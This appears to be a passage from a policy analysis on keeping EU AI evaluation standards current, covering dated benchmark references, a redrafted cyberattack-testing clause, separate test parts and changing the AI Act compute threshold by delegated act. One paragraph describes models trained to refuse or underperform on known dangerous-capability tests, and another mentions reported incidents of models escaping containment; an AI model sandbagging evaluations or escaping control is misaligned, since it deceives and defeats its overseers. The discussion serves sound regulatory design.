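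Two years later the Court went further on harmonised standards. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mainly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court held that disclosure served an overriding public interest, because these standards form part of EU law and people need to know what it requires. According to EUbusiness, the October 2026 proposal would create repositories with free access to standards developed under EU law.

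The judgment concerned the standards themselves, so it did not settle whether people can also demand access to the documents a standard refers to. If normative references are an integral part of the standard, as the Commission's handbook states, the same reasoning should apply to them. A committee should therefore assume that anything it cites will become public. This is not a problem for open-source catalogues, which are already public, but a company that sells access to its tests may object.

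Publishing a test creates problems for AI that it does not create for glass or tobacco. It makes the test easier to train on, and publishing questions about biological weapons could itself be dangerous. One solution is to publish the test's specification, including the task types, the scoring rule and the way the keeper selects new tasks, while keeping the individual tasks secret. But a secret test has to be run by somebody who holds the tasks, and CENELEC's drafting rules forbid clauses that impose assessment by a particular party. A standard could therefore offer such a test as an option but could hardly make it the only way to comply.

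### The American rule

United States federal law makes fixed editions the general rule. Agencies often incorporate private standards into their regulations by reference, which gives the standards the force of law. Under section 51.1 of Title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the incorporation covers only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved, not later amendments or revisions. To adopt a new edition, the agency must change its regulation and publish the change. The material must also be reasonably available to the people it affects.

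The American rule is nearly the same as European practice. It provides the same certainty as a dated reference, with the same risk that old texts stay in force. It is stricter, however, because it has no exception for changes that a committee has considered in advance. It also has greater legal consequences, since an incorporated standard normally binds companies, while a harmonised standard only gives them a presumption of conformity.

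### Three ways to keep a date and still move

A standard can refer to a versioned snapshot of a catalogue, which is one frozen release with a number, a date and a permanent copy. This satisfies the rules on dated references and lets a provider prove years later which tasks it had to run. However, the standard keeps referring to the old release until it is amended, which would take an estimated 18 to 27 months. A snapshot of a fast-moving catalogue is therefore only slightly better than a benchmark copied into the standard, although it does save the committee from writing and maintaining the test.

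*Fixed criteria.* If the standard instead sets criteria for choosing a test, a catalogue can help without legal force, because its published scores and task details show whether a test meets the criteria. No reference needs updating, and the catalogue's maintainer has no power that could raise a *Meroni* problem.

The criteria still have to pass the assessment before citation. According to CEN and CENELEC, tests that could not be reproduced and room for arbitrary choices were among the main reasons why drafts failed between January 2024 and November 2025. CENELEC also objects to standards that let users decide on the specification, and bans phrases such as "sufficiently strong". A criterion such as "a suitably difficult test" would therefore fail. Two auditors would reach the same answer if the criterion required at least 100 tasks and the best model had to have failed at least a fifth of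 them.

A standard can name a dated test and also allow other tests that meet its criteria. Changes to the catalogue then never remove a provider's presumption of conformity, because the named test remains available. This removes the Commission's main practical objection to undated references. But the standard needs an expiry date for the named test, or providers can keep using it after it has become too easy. This is in line with Akhtar and colleagues' advice to decide in advance when to retire a benchmark.

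Combining all three works better than using any one alone. The snapshot gives certainty at the start, the criteria let providers move to a newer test, and the expiry date eventually requires them to.

### When the catalogue fails

Catalogues can change or disappear quickly. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 to compare open models on a common set of tests. In June 2024 it replaced all six tests because they had become too easy and some models had been trained on the answers. In March 2025 it retired the leaderboard. An undated reference to the leaderboard would have led to an entirely different set of tests after about a year and to a discontinued catalogue less than nine months later. With a dated reference, the original tests would still have applied, although Hugging Face no longer considered them useful.

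CEN's rules offer some protection against abandonment. The issuing organisation must allow free reproduction of the document for CEN's purposes, the committee's secretariat keeps a copy and monitors the document's development, and the secretary asks the organisation to report any revision or withdrawal. For a benchmark, the committee would also need the tasks, the software and any scoring model, and somebody would have to check from time to time that they still run.

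A keeper may also weaken a test while still maintaining it. It could drop the hardest tasks because they are expensive to run, change the scoring, or give in to developers who fund its work. Such changes can be hard to notice, as Zhu's findings on silent revisions of safety frameworks suggest. A keeper that wants a standard to rely on its catalogue should therefore leave numbered releases unaltered, publish every material change with the reasons for it and whether it makes the test stricter or weaker, and disclose who funds the work. Developers should be able to report faults in a task but should not vote on whether to remove it.

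If developers know the tests, the effect depends on what a high score means. In AILuminate, a good result shows that a chatbot avoids harmful answers, so training on the prompts makes a model look safer than it is. In CyberChain, a high score triggers safeguards, so a model that has memorised the solutions looks more dangerous than it is. The developer gains nothing from that, but would gain from training the model to refuse the known tasks or perform badly on them. Checking for memorised answers suits a test of coding skill but would miss this. A stricter rule would count every refusal as a solved task, which gives the developer a reason to test a version of the model that does not refuse.

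### The cyberattack clause repaired

With these points in mind, the committee could rewrite Clause 7.3:

> **7.3.1** Before releasing a model, the provider shall test whether the model can carry out a multi-step cyberattack without human help. It shall use either CyberChain-100 (release 1.0 of 15 January 2027), if it releases the model before 1 January 2029, or a published test that meets the criteria in 7.3.2 on the day the evaluation begins, if it releases the model within six months of that day. **7.3.2** The published test shall have a permanent release number, have remained unchanged for at least three months and contain at least 100 tasks, each of which a human expert has solved. No published result shall show a model solving more than 80% of the tasks. The test's publisher shall have reported how many tasks each of at least five professional security testers solved in one week. **7.3.3**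 The provider shall apply the safeguards in Clause 9 if the model solves 50 or more tasks in CyberChain-100 or, in another test, at least half as many tasks as the median professional tester. A refusal counts as a solved task. **7.3.4** From 1 January 2029, if no published test meets the criteria, the provider shall apply the safeguards in Clause 9. **7.3.5** The provider shall keep a copy of the test and a record of its release number, the set-up and the results.

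A note could add that a particular catalogue lists candidate tests and their scores. Because a note contains no requirements, a mistake in the catalogue could not change the standard.

Suppose CyberChain-200 appears on 1 February 2028, and five professional testers have solved 104, 110, 120, 131 and 150 of its 200 tasks. The median is 120, so safeguards apply from 60 solved tasks. If the best model has solved 70 tasks, or 35%, the test qualifies from 1 May. A provider can switch to it after three months instead of waiting 18 months or more for an amendment. From January 2029, the provider can no longer rely on the expired route. If CyberChain-100 is unexpectedly still difficult by then, a provider may keep using it as long as it meets the criteria.

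The answers to the four assessment questions differ considerably between this clause and a simple reference:

| Question | Dated reference | Undated reference | Repaired clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which text applies on a given date? | The named release | The latest release, which may be hard to reconstruct | The cited clause, with the test the provider recorded |
| Does the presumption cover a newer test? | Only after an amendment and its citation | In theory at once, but the Commission may refuse citation | Yes, if the test meets the criteria and the Commission has cited the clause without restriction |
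| How long does protection last after a change? | Until the end date in the citation decision | It can end the same day | Until the expiry date for CyberChain-100; up to six months after an evaluation begins for other tests |
| Who controls the content? | The committee and the Commission | The catalogue's keeper | The committee and the Commission set the criteria; test publishers supply the tests and data |

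The effect on the presumption of conformity is the least certain. The dated reference to CyberChain-100 would need the Commission's agreement because the benchmark comes from outside the recognised standards organisations. An assessor might also treat "a published test that meets all the criteria" as, in effect, an undated reference. The committee could reply that the criteria are part of the cited text and that no outside body can change them, but this argument has not yet been tested in a citation under the AI Act. If the Commission disagreed, it could cite the standard with a notice limiting the presumption to evaluations with CyberChain-100. Providers could then rely on the presumption until the end of 2028 and would need a new citation after that.

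Test publishers would still have some influence over the outcome through their choice of testers. Weak testers would lower the limit for safeguards, and exceptionally strong ones would raise it. A provider could even fund a test that looked easy but whose professional testers were all among the best in the world. The committee could limit this by defining the testers' qualifications and excluding tests that the provider had paid for. These definitions would change more slowly than the benchmarks, so they could go into the fixed text.

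## Annexes and parts of a standard that are updated on their own

Under the repaired clause, new cyber tests come from outside publishers. If JTC 21 prefers to choose the tests itself, it could put them in a living annex, which is an annex or separate part updated on its own schedule while the main text stays fixed. The main text would require testing for cyberattacks, and the annex would name CyberChain-100 and set the limit of 50 solved tasks.

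EU practice requires a new assessment and citation when a test that providers have to run is replaced, even if the test is in a separate part of the standard. This removes what would be the main advantage of separating it, but a separate part can still keep the change small and leave the rest of the standard and its citation unchanged.

### Where the tests could go

An informative annex gives explanations or examples. A provider can comply with the standard without following the annex, so a test listed there creates no duty and adds nothing to the presumption of conformity. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a change to any part of a European standard has to go through the same procedure as the original text, with no exception for annexes. A list of recommended tests that changes often therefore has to be kept outside the standard, for instance on a website or in a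 technical report. National bodies approve a technical report by simple majority in a 12-week vote, without a public enquiry.

An informative annex can also have legal weight. CENELEC's *Drafting EN IEC standards for citation in the OJEU* confirms that the mapping annex is informative, yet the scope of the presumption of conformity depends on it.

Requirements in a normative annex have the same force as those in the main text. Moving the CyberChain-100 test from Clause 7.3 to a normative annex shows readers that it is likely to change, but JTC 21 still needs an amendment to replace it. CEN-CENELEC publish no more than three separate amendments to a standard, so yearly changes would force a new edition in the fourth year. In urgent cases, the Technical Board may shorten the periods for an amendment.

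A separate part of a standard has its own editions and its own citation. For example, the Commission's list of standards for low-voltage equipment, published by EUR-Lex (2024), has a separate entry for EN 60335-1:2012, the general safety requirements for household appliances. Other parts of that series cover particular products, such as toasters. A standard for model providers could likewise put general duties in Part 1, cyber tests in Part 2 and tests for biological risks in Part 3.

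This works only if Part 1 contains no normative reference to Part 2. Part 2 should instead refer to a dated edition of Part 1, so that the committee can replace the cyber tests alone. If Part 1 told providers to use the 2027 edition of Part 2, a later edition of Part 2 would have no effect until the committee also amended Part 1. An undated reference would avoid this, but the Commission usually objects to undated references.

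However, a new edition of Part 1 requires an update of every test part. This should be tolerable, since general duties may last five years or more. If several parts must change together, CEN allows them to refer to each other's drafts, provided the committee develops them in parallel and submits them as a package.

### Procedures for standards that change often

Some standards outside the EU's citation system already have parts that change much faster than the main text. The joint procedures of ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, IEC, provide for maintenance agencies, registration authorities and standards kept as databases (ISO/IEC, 2026). In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) allows continuous maintenance, in which a committee accepts proposals for changes at any time.

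| Procedure | Who approves a change | How quickly | How users learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance agency | The agency, within powers granted by ISO's or IEC's technical management board | Depends on the agency's own rules | The agency or ISO publishes the new entry |
| Registration authority | The authority, by applying the standard's rules to each application | As applications arrive | Usually a public register |
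| Standard as a database | National bodies, through a vote | About 28 weeks by default | The database; direct notice goes to committees and the proposer |
| Continuous maintenance | The standard's committee, then ANSI | Depends on the developer's programme; public review usually takes 30 to 60 days | Published addenda and new editions |

Maintenance agencies suit standards that consist largely of codes. The agency for country codes generally follows United Nations names. SIX, a Swiss financial company, maintains the currency codes and publishes numbered changes with their effective dates. Neither decides whether a country or currency exists. An agency that chose a replacement for CyberChain-100 would have much more discretion, because its choice of test and limit would help determine which models need safeguards. That would raise the *Meroni* problem again.

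Registration authorities have a narrower task. The International ISBN Agency, for example, coordinates the numbering of books under a standard that defines what an ISBN is and how it works. Giving a new book a number doesn't change the standard. An authority for AI tests could record which tests meet criteria in the standard, as long as applying the criteria required little judgment.

The database procedure gives national bodies more control. Once a committee has created the database through the ordinary enquiry and approval stages, ISO and IEC treat a new entry as maintenance rather than new work. The default schedule allows four weeks to prepare a change request, eight for comments, four to revise it, six for a vote, four to report the result and two to publish. The group that handles requests must include representatives of at least five countries, and each country has one vote. The managers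 can send purely editorial changes straight to publication.

A recent example is IEC 61987-100, on the properties of industrial automation devices, which IEC develops and maintains as a live database, according to iTeh Standards (2025). IEC 82474-1, on declaring the materials in a product, is closer to what an AI standard would need. According to iTeh Standards' *Material declaration*, it uses separate reference lists, including one of substances that companies have to declare, and sets rules for managing changes to them.

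A database of AI tests would need stronger safeguards for users than the general procedure provides. A provider that belongs to no committee would have to check the database for changes, since the rules do not require anyone to notify it. When a committee changes the structure of a database, it only has to consider which previous versions to keep available. A provider that must show years later which test it ran needs every version to remain accessible.

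ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, uses continuous maintenance for its building energy standard, 90.1. Anyone can propose a change to any part of it. ASHRAE publishes approved changes as addenda and combines them into a new edition every three years. However, an American regulation that incorporates a particular edition does not include later addenda. A continuously updated European standard would have the same problem when it is cited. In any case, CEN and CENELEC's common rules have no equivalent of the database procedure.

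### The European annex that fixes dates

The EU has a way to change an annex while the main text stays the same. IEC usually leaves the references in its standards undated. When CENELEC adopts such a standard, it adds an Annex ZA that lists each reference with a particular edition and the corresponding European standard. European users follow the dated editions, while the international text keeps its undated references. CEN does the same for ISO standards with a table inside its own Annex ZA. The rest of CEN's Annex ZA maps clauses to legal requirements, which CENELEC does in a separate Annex ZZ.

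The table can change what users have to do. In one example from CEN's instructions, an international standard for small boats refers to the 2013 edition of a standard on fuel systems. If ISO has withdrawn that edition, the European table can replace it with the 2023 edition. In another, the table replaces a withdrawn standard on electrical systems with one that has a different number. CEN therefore asks committees to assess how such changes affect the clauses that support the presumption of conformity.

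How easily the committee can change the annex depends on when it acts. Once the final vote on an IEC standard has begun, CENELEC can alter the main text only through separate European modifications. The committee can still revise Annex ZA or ZZ, but the Technical Board has to approve the new version before publication. Adding either annex after publication requires a new work item, a Technical Board decision and a separate amendment, according to CENELEC's *Matrix for the preparation of common modifications* (2023).

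One such amendment, A11 to EN IEC 62841-4-5 on electric tools, added both annexes to an international standard that CENELEC had already adopted (text published by the Slovenian standards body SIST, 2022). It also changed some of the technical content.

Annex ZA would be useful for AI tests if JTC 21 adopted an international standard on model evaluation that referred to a separate ISO standard for cyber tests. This European annex could specify the 2027 edition of the ISO cyber standard, and an amendment could later replace that edition with a newer one. Europe would not have to reopen the international text, which could avoid a long negotiation in ISO. But Annex ZA is meant to fix references to particular editions, and each change after publication goes through the European procedure, so the annex is a poor precedent for one that updates automatically.

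### Which changes need a new citation

An annex cannot change on its own, mainly because the Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, including its annexes, and an amended annex is a different text from the one cited. The Commission already treats documents that a standard only refers to as an integral part of it, so it could hardly treat the standard's own normative annex less strictly.

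| Change | Procedure at CEN and CENELEC | New assessment and citation |
|---|---|---|
| New score on a list outside the standard | None | No |
| New register entry under criteria in the cited text | None | Probably not, but untested under the AI Act |
| New example in an informative annex | Amendment | Needed for the amended text, though the old text gives the same protection |
| Change to the mapping annex | Amendment | Yes |
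| New edition in the European reference table | Amendment | Yes |
| New test or limit in a normative annex | Amendment | Yes |
| New edition of a test part | New edition of that part | Yes, but only for that part |

A supporter of living annexes could answer that the Commission should assess the updating procedure once, instead of every update. This would save months each time if the procedure were open and the committee competent. But the Commission would have to accept tests before they were written, which is also why it objects to undated references. Parliament and Council could allow such advance approval in the new standardisation regulation, but they would have to limit what the annex could change and let the Commission suspend a faulty update.

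Until then, a new annex published before the Commission cites it has the same effect as any other uncited amendment. If JTC 21 replaces the CyberChain-100 test in a normative annex in November and the Commission cites the change in January, a provider that releases a model in December has the presumption of conformity for its cyber evaluation only if it ran CyberChain-100.

The committee can ease the changeover by first adding CyberChain-200 as an alternative, then deleting CyberChain-100 in a later amendment. Until then, a provider that still uses CyberChain-100 complies with both the cited text and the published one. This approach suits a test that is becoming too easy, but the committee should remove a test with a serious fault at once.

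Conversely, late annexes can delay the legal effect of a finished main text. If the European annexes to an IEC standard are not ready a week before the final vote, CENELEC removes the standard's link to EU legislation until a separate amendment supplies them. Until then, the standard gives no presumption of conformity, even if its main text is technically sound.

### The cyberattack clause as a separate part

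The most practical version of a living annex is therefore a separate test part. Part 1 would contain the lasting duty:

> **Part 1:2027, Clause 7.3** Before releasing a model, the provider shall evaluate it for each risk category in Table 2. The provider shall record the test, its release number, the set-up and the result.

The test and the limit would be in Part 2. Its 2027 edition names CyberChain-100, and the next edition replaces it:

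> **Part 2:2028, Clause 4** This part applies together with Part 1:2027. To evaluate a model for multi-step cyberattacks, the provider shall run CyberChain-200, release 1.0, as specified in Annex A. If the model solves 60 or more of the 200 tasks, the provider shall apply the safeguards in Clause 9 of Part 1:2027. A refusal counts as a solved task.

The committee could start this edition under a faster procedure that CEN and CENELEC are introducing in two steps, according to their *Improving the EN Development Process*. From the last quarter of 2026, the formal vote takes four weeks instead of eight, and national bodies get four weeks to prepare for the enquiry. From the first quarter of 2027, experts may start drafting during the vote on the proposal, and direct publication after a positive enquiry becomes the default unless the committee agrees on technical changes.

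The estimates below assume that evaluators have already tried out CyberChain-200 and that the committee has a text ready. They are otherwise based on the times for EN 18286, adjusted for the new procedure.

| Stage | Months without technical changes after the enquiry | Months with technical changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and first assessment | 3 | 3 |
| National preparation | 1 | 1 |
| Enquiry | 3 | 3 |
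| From enquiry to approval | 1.5 | 5 |
| Approval to citation | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **11.5** | **15** |

If work starts on 1 February 2028, providers can rely on CyberChain-200 from mid-January 2029 at the earliest. An amendment to a normative annex would take just as long, because it goes through the same stages. With a separate part, however, a dispute over cyber tests cannot delay or endanger the citation of the general duties.

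The parts of the standard that apply on a given date are those the Commission has cited by then. A provider releasing a model in December 2028 would record that it followed Part 1:2027 and Part 2:2027. Valid combinations become harder to track with five or six test parts, each with its own overlap between editions, so CEN and CENELEC should publish a dated list of them.

Each part has its own mapping annex, and Part 1 should not claim to cover cyber testing on its own. The presumption of conformity covers CyberChain-200 once the Commission cites Part 2:2028. If the Commission refuses to cite it, providers keep the presumption for Part 1 and for the older cyber tests in Part 2:2027. The presumption under Part 2:2027 lasts until the end date the Commission publishes for that part, and the other parts are unaffected.

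Under this route, JTC 21 chooses the tests and the Commission assesses them, so the choice does not depend on an outside catalogue. However, consumer groups and small companies would have to follow several projects at once. The faster procedure adds another risk, because CEN and CENELEC will proceed to publication unless the committee tells them what it wants to do within six weeks of a positive enquiry. An overloaded committee could therefore let a faulty test through. For test parts, the committee should decide in advance who will review the comments and report back.

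Providers could switch tests in less than 11.5 months if Part 2 also accepted any test that meets fixed criteria, like those in the previous version of the clause, and a registration authority listed the tests that qualify. If a test had to remain unchanged for three months and the authority needed another month to check it, providers could switch after about four months. The list would only be evidence that a test qualifies, because a provider that used a wrongly listed test would still have failed the criteria in the cited text. The AI Office would be a good body to keep the list, since it would find it hard to fault a provider for using a test it had listed itself.

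## Changing the compute threshold by delegated act

A new edition of a test part changes which cyber test a provider has to run, but only for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Whether a model falls into that category depends mainly on a compute threshold in the AI Act. Standards bodies cannot change this threshold, but the Commission can do so by delegated act, without reopening the rest of the Act.

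### What the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to judge before a model exists, Article 51(2) provides that a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (FLOP). A floating point operation is one calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The threshold counts the total number of operations, regardless of how fast the computers perform them.

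Unlike the presumption of conformity, this presumption works against the provider, because it brings the model under the extra duties in Article 55.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as a model with systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) supports a fairly generous reading of this exception, arguing that because the Act defines high-impact capabilities and systemic risk separately, a model needs both to be classified this way.

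The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes designating ESM3, a protein-design model that took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. The proposal relies partly on the unusual type of data the model takes in and produces. Changing the threshold therefore changes which models are classified automatically, but does not fully determine which models the Commission can designate.

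Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithms or hardware become more efficient, but it sets no deadline. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting the thresholds automatically. The Commission has to judge when a change is necessary, and it can put off that judgement for a long time.

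### A model just below the line

A provider can estimate training compute before training begins. For a language model, the usual formula is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable values that the model learns) and *D* the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* includes only the active ones.

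Take a model with 110 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1.1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The result is 1% below the threshold. The provider has 10²³ FLOP left, enough to train the model on about 150 billion more tokens. It will probably need more than that, because Recital 111 of the Act also counts compute used besides the main training run to enhance the model's capabilities before release, such as for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, mostly to improve reasoning. If this provider did the same, its total would be about 1.24 × 10²⁵ FLOP and it would have to notify.

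The formula is also approximate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. If the formula underestimated the 110-billion-parameter model's compute by the same proportion, the actual figure would be about 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

The provider can check the result against its hardware records. Suppose it used 5,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The chips would need about 57 days to reach 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another 14 hours would take them over the threshold. Erben and colleagues prefer this hardware-based method for regulation because it reveals less about the model's design, but they recommend that providers report both figures. The two methods usually agree closely if all the information is available, but can differ by a factor of two if some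 of it has to be guessed. Erben and colleagues also suggest that the rules allow a margin of error.

Under Article 53(5), the Commission could also adopt a delegated act specifying how providers measure and calculate certain items in their technical documentation, including training compute. A provider at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might find a fixed method more useful than a new threshold, since it would at least know whether it was above or below the threshold.

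### The procedure under Article 97

A delegated act rests on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets the legislator give the Commission power to change non-essential parts of a law. Article 97 of the AI Act sets the conditions. Before adopting an act, the Commission must consult experts named by each Member State, and it normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. After adoption, it notifies Parliament and Council at the same time. Either can object within three months or extend this period by another three months. If both say early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner.

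| Step | What happens | Months, quick case | Months, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The Commission gathers evidence and writes a draft | 2 | 6 |
| Consultation | National experts and the public comment | 2 | 3 |
| Adoption | The Commission revises, translates and adopts the act | 1 | 2 |
| Objection period | Parliament and Council decide whether to object | 3 | 6 |
| Publication | The act appears in the Official Journal and enters into force | 1 | 1 |
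| **Total** | | **9** | **18** |

The Act sets only the objection period, and the other times are estimates. Article 97 has no emergency procedure, so even an urgent change has to wait until the objection period ends, unless both the Parliament and the Council waive it.

At nine to 18 months, a delegated act is faster than an ordinary amendment to a standard, which takes an estimated 18 to 27 months, but not obviously faster than legislation. The Commission published its draft of the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, and the final regulation entered into force just over eight months later. A delegated act would take about seven to 12 months from its published draft. Its real advantage is its narrow scope, because Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but cannot rewrite it, so changing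 one number does not lead to a negotiation over the whole Act.

Objections are also difficult to organise. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just of those voting. The Council needs a qualified majority, so France and Germany could not block an act on their own.

Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time. Revocation prevents further acts but does not affect those already in force, so a provider can rely on a threshold that the Commission has already changed. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and is then automatically extended for another five, unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the period ends.

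The EU courts could also annul a delegated act if the Commission used Article 51(3) to change an essential element of the AI Act. Moving the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would be safe, because the article expressly allows it. Abolishing the compute presumption and classifying models by benchmark alone would be riskier. The article allows the Commission to amend thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, which suggests adding to the existing test rather than removing it.

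### Coverage and content

Changing the threshold alters which providers have to meet the duties in Article 55, but not what a standard requires of them. Suppose the Commission has cited a standard that names CyberChain-100, and then raises the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. A provider whose model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train may no longer have to evaluate it for systemic risks. A provider whose model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP has the same duties as before, and still gets the presumption of conformity by using CyberChain-100, even if that test is outdated.

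A standard should therefore not copy the threshold into its own text. If its scope clause referred to "models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP", a delegated act changing the threshold would make the clause outdated, and correcting it would require an amendment and a new citation.

The Commission can also update three annexes. One of them, Annex XIII, lists the criteria for designating individual models, which Article 52(4) allows the Commission to specify and update. The criteria include compute, the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the types of input and output, benchmark results, and the model's reach. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Updating these criteria, like moving the threshold, affects who is covered.

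Amendments to Annexes XI and XII, by contrast, change the minimum contents of the documentation. If the Commission added a new item to Annex XI, such as the compute a model uses to answer difficult questions, every provider subject to that annex would have to document it. An older cited standard on documentation would still give a presumption of conformity for the items it covers, but not for the new one, so it would cover a smaller share of the requirements even though its text and citation were unchanged. The Commission should therefore announce such changes early enough for JTC 21 to prepare an amendment to the standard.

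The European Parliament and Council seem comfortable with delegated acts. In the Digital Omnibus, they gave the Commission a further delegated power, to limit AI Act requirements for products where other EU safety law already gives equivalent protection.

### How many models cross the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models with estimated training compute of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, in a list that runs to about mid-2025. It gives compute figures for 25 of them. Two of these models are at exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, so they do not exceed the legal threshold. For the other eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch infers from the developer's resources and the model's performance that training probably reached this scale. Another 22 models might also exceed the threshold.

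Only two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch estimates xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ with fairly high precision. Its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a probable range that starts at half the higher threshold. Some of the eight models without estimates could also exceed that threshold.

These estimates are too rough to classify a model near the threshold, so a regulator needs the developer's own records. Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In its wider database, it treats speculative figures as accurate only to within a factor of 30.

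Counts of models above a threshold also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure was about 10 in its cautious scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. The projection counts each main training run once, so a regulator that treated heavily modified versions as separate models would count more.

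If the middle projection is right, a threshold of 10²⁶ in early 2027 would cover about as many models as 10²⁵ covered in mid-2025. Compute growth gives a similar result. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 17 months. A delegated act that raised the threshold tenfold but took 18 months to prepare would only offset the growth in compute during those months.

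An automatic formula would avoid this delay, but different formulas give very different thresholds. If the threshold had grown fivefold a year since negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, it would now be about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is more than twice the largest known training run, which Epoch AI lists as Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶, so no known model would be covered. Erben and colleagues discuss setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run, which would give about 5 × 10²⁵. Developers often keep their compute secret, so this formula would let them influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

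### The debate of 2025 and 2026

Pressure to raise the threshold was already strong when the obligations for model providers began to apply in August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a mechanism for providers to rebut the classification. Article 52 already allows rebuttal, but only in exceptional cases. The Commission planned to brief Member States on 18 September about an update and preferred to keep the matter separate from its broader simplification of digital law.

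In October 2025, the European Commission (2025) presented six studies by outside experts for its Joint Research Centre. The study by Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and two reviews a year. The others covered topics such as identifying high-impact capabilities and measuring a model's reach. The six studies informed the Commission's work but did not represent its position.

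Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were about to pass it. The Omnibus then left Article 51 unchanged. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold, and the scientific panel does not appear to have issued an opinion on it.

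The panel's members took office only in June 2026 and have since worked on other matters. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that they contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models escaped containment. At the meeting on 23 November, they discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The subjects listed did not include the threshold, but members can propose topics and could still raise it.

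### The case for a higher threshold

The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports a higher threshold, because it covers only capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. GPT-4, which Epoch estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was among the most advanced models in 2023 but is far behind the leading models of 2026. A threshold that still covers models of that generation no longer reflects the state of the art, so it meets the condition in Article 51(3) for changing it.

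Erben and colleagues add the practical argument that the threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that older models probably do not pose systemic risks. Society may also adapt to a capability, for instance because defenders use AI to find the same software flaws as attackers. But their recommended threshold of 10²⁶ already looks temporary, because it would soon cover more than 20 models under Epoch's middle projection.

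The AI Office also has limited staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is roughly one person for each of the 33 models that were above the threshold in mid-2025, and many more have probably crossed it since. But the staff shortage only partly supports raising the threshold, because Article 55 makes providers evaluate their own models and the AI Office can choose which ones to examine closely.

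A higher threshold would serve French commercial interests. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would release it from the presumption. The French position may still be right, but these interests are a reason for the Commission to publish the evidence behind any new threshold.

### The case for keeping it

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so models at a fixed threshold become more capable each year. If the aim is to cover every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold should be lowered rather than raised, because a dangerous capability remains dangerous even when newer models exceed it. The argument from the Act's definition of "high-impact" is weaker here, because Article 51(3) lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for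 amending the threshold.

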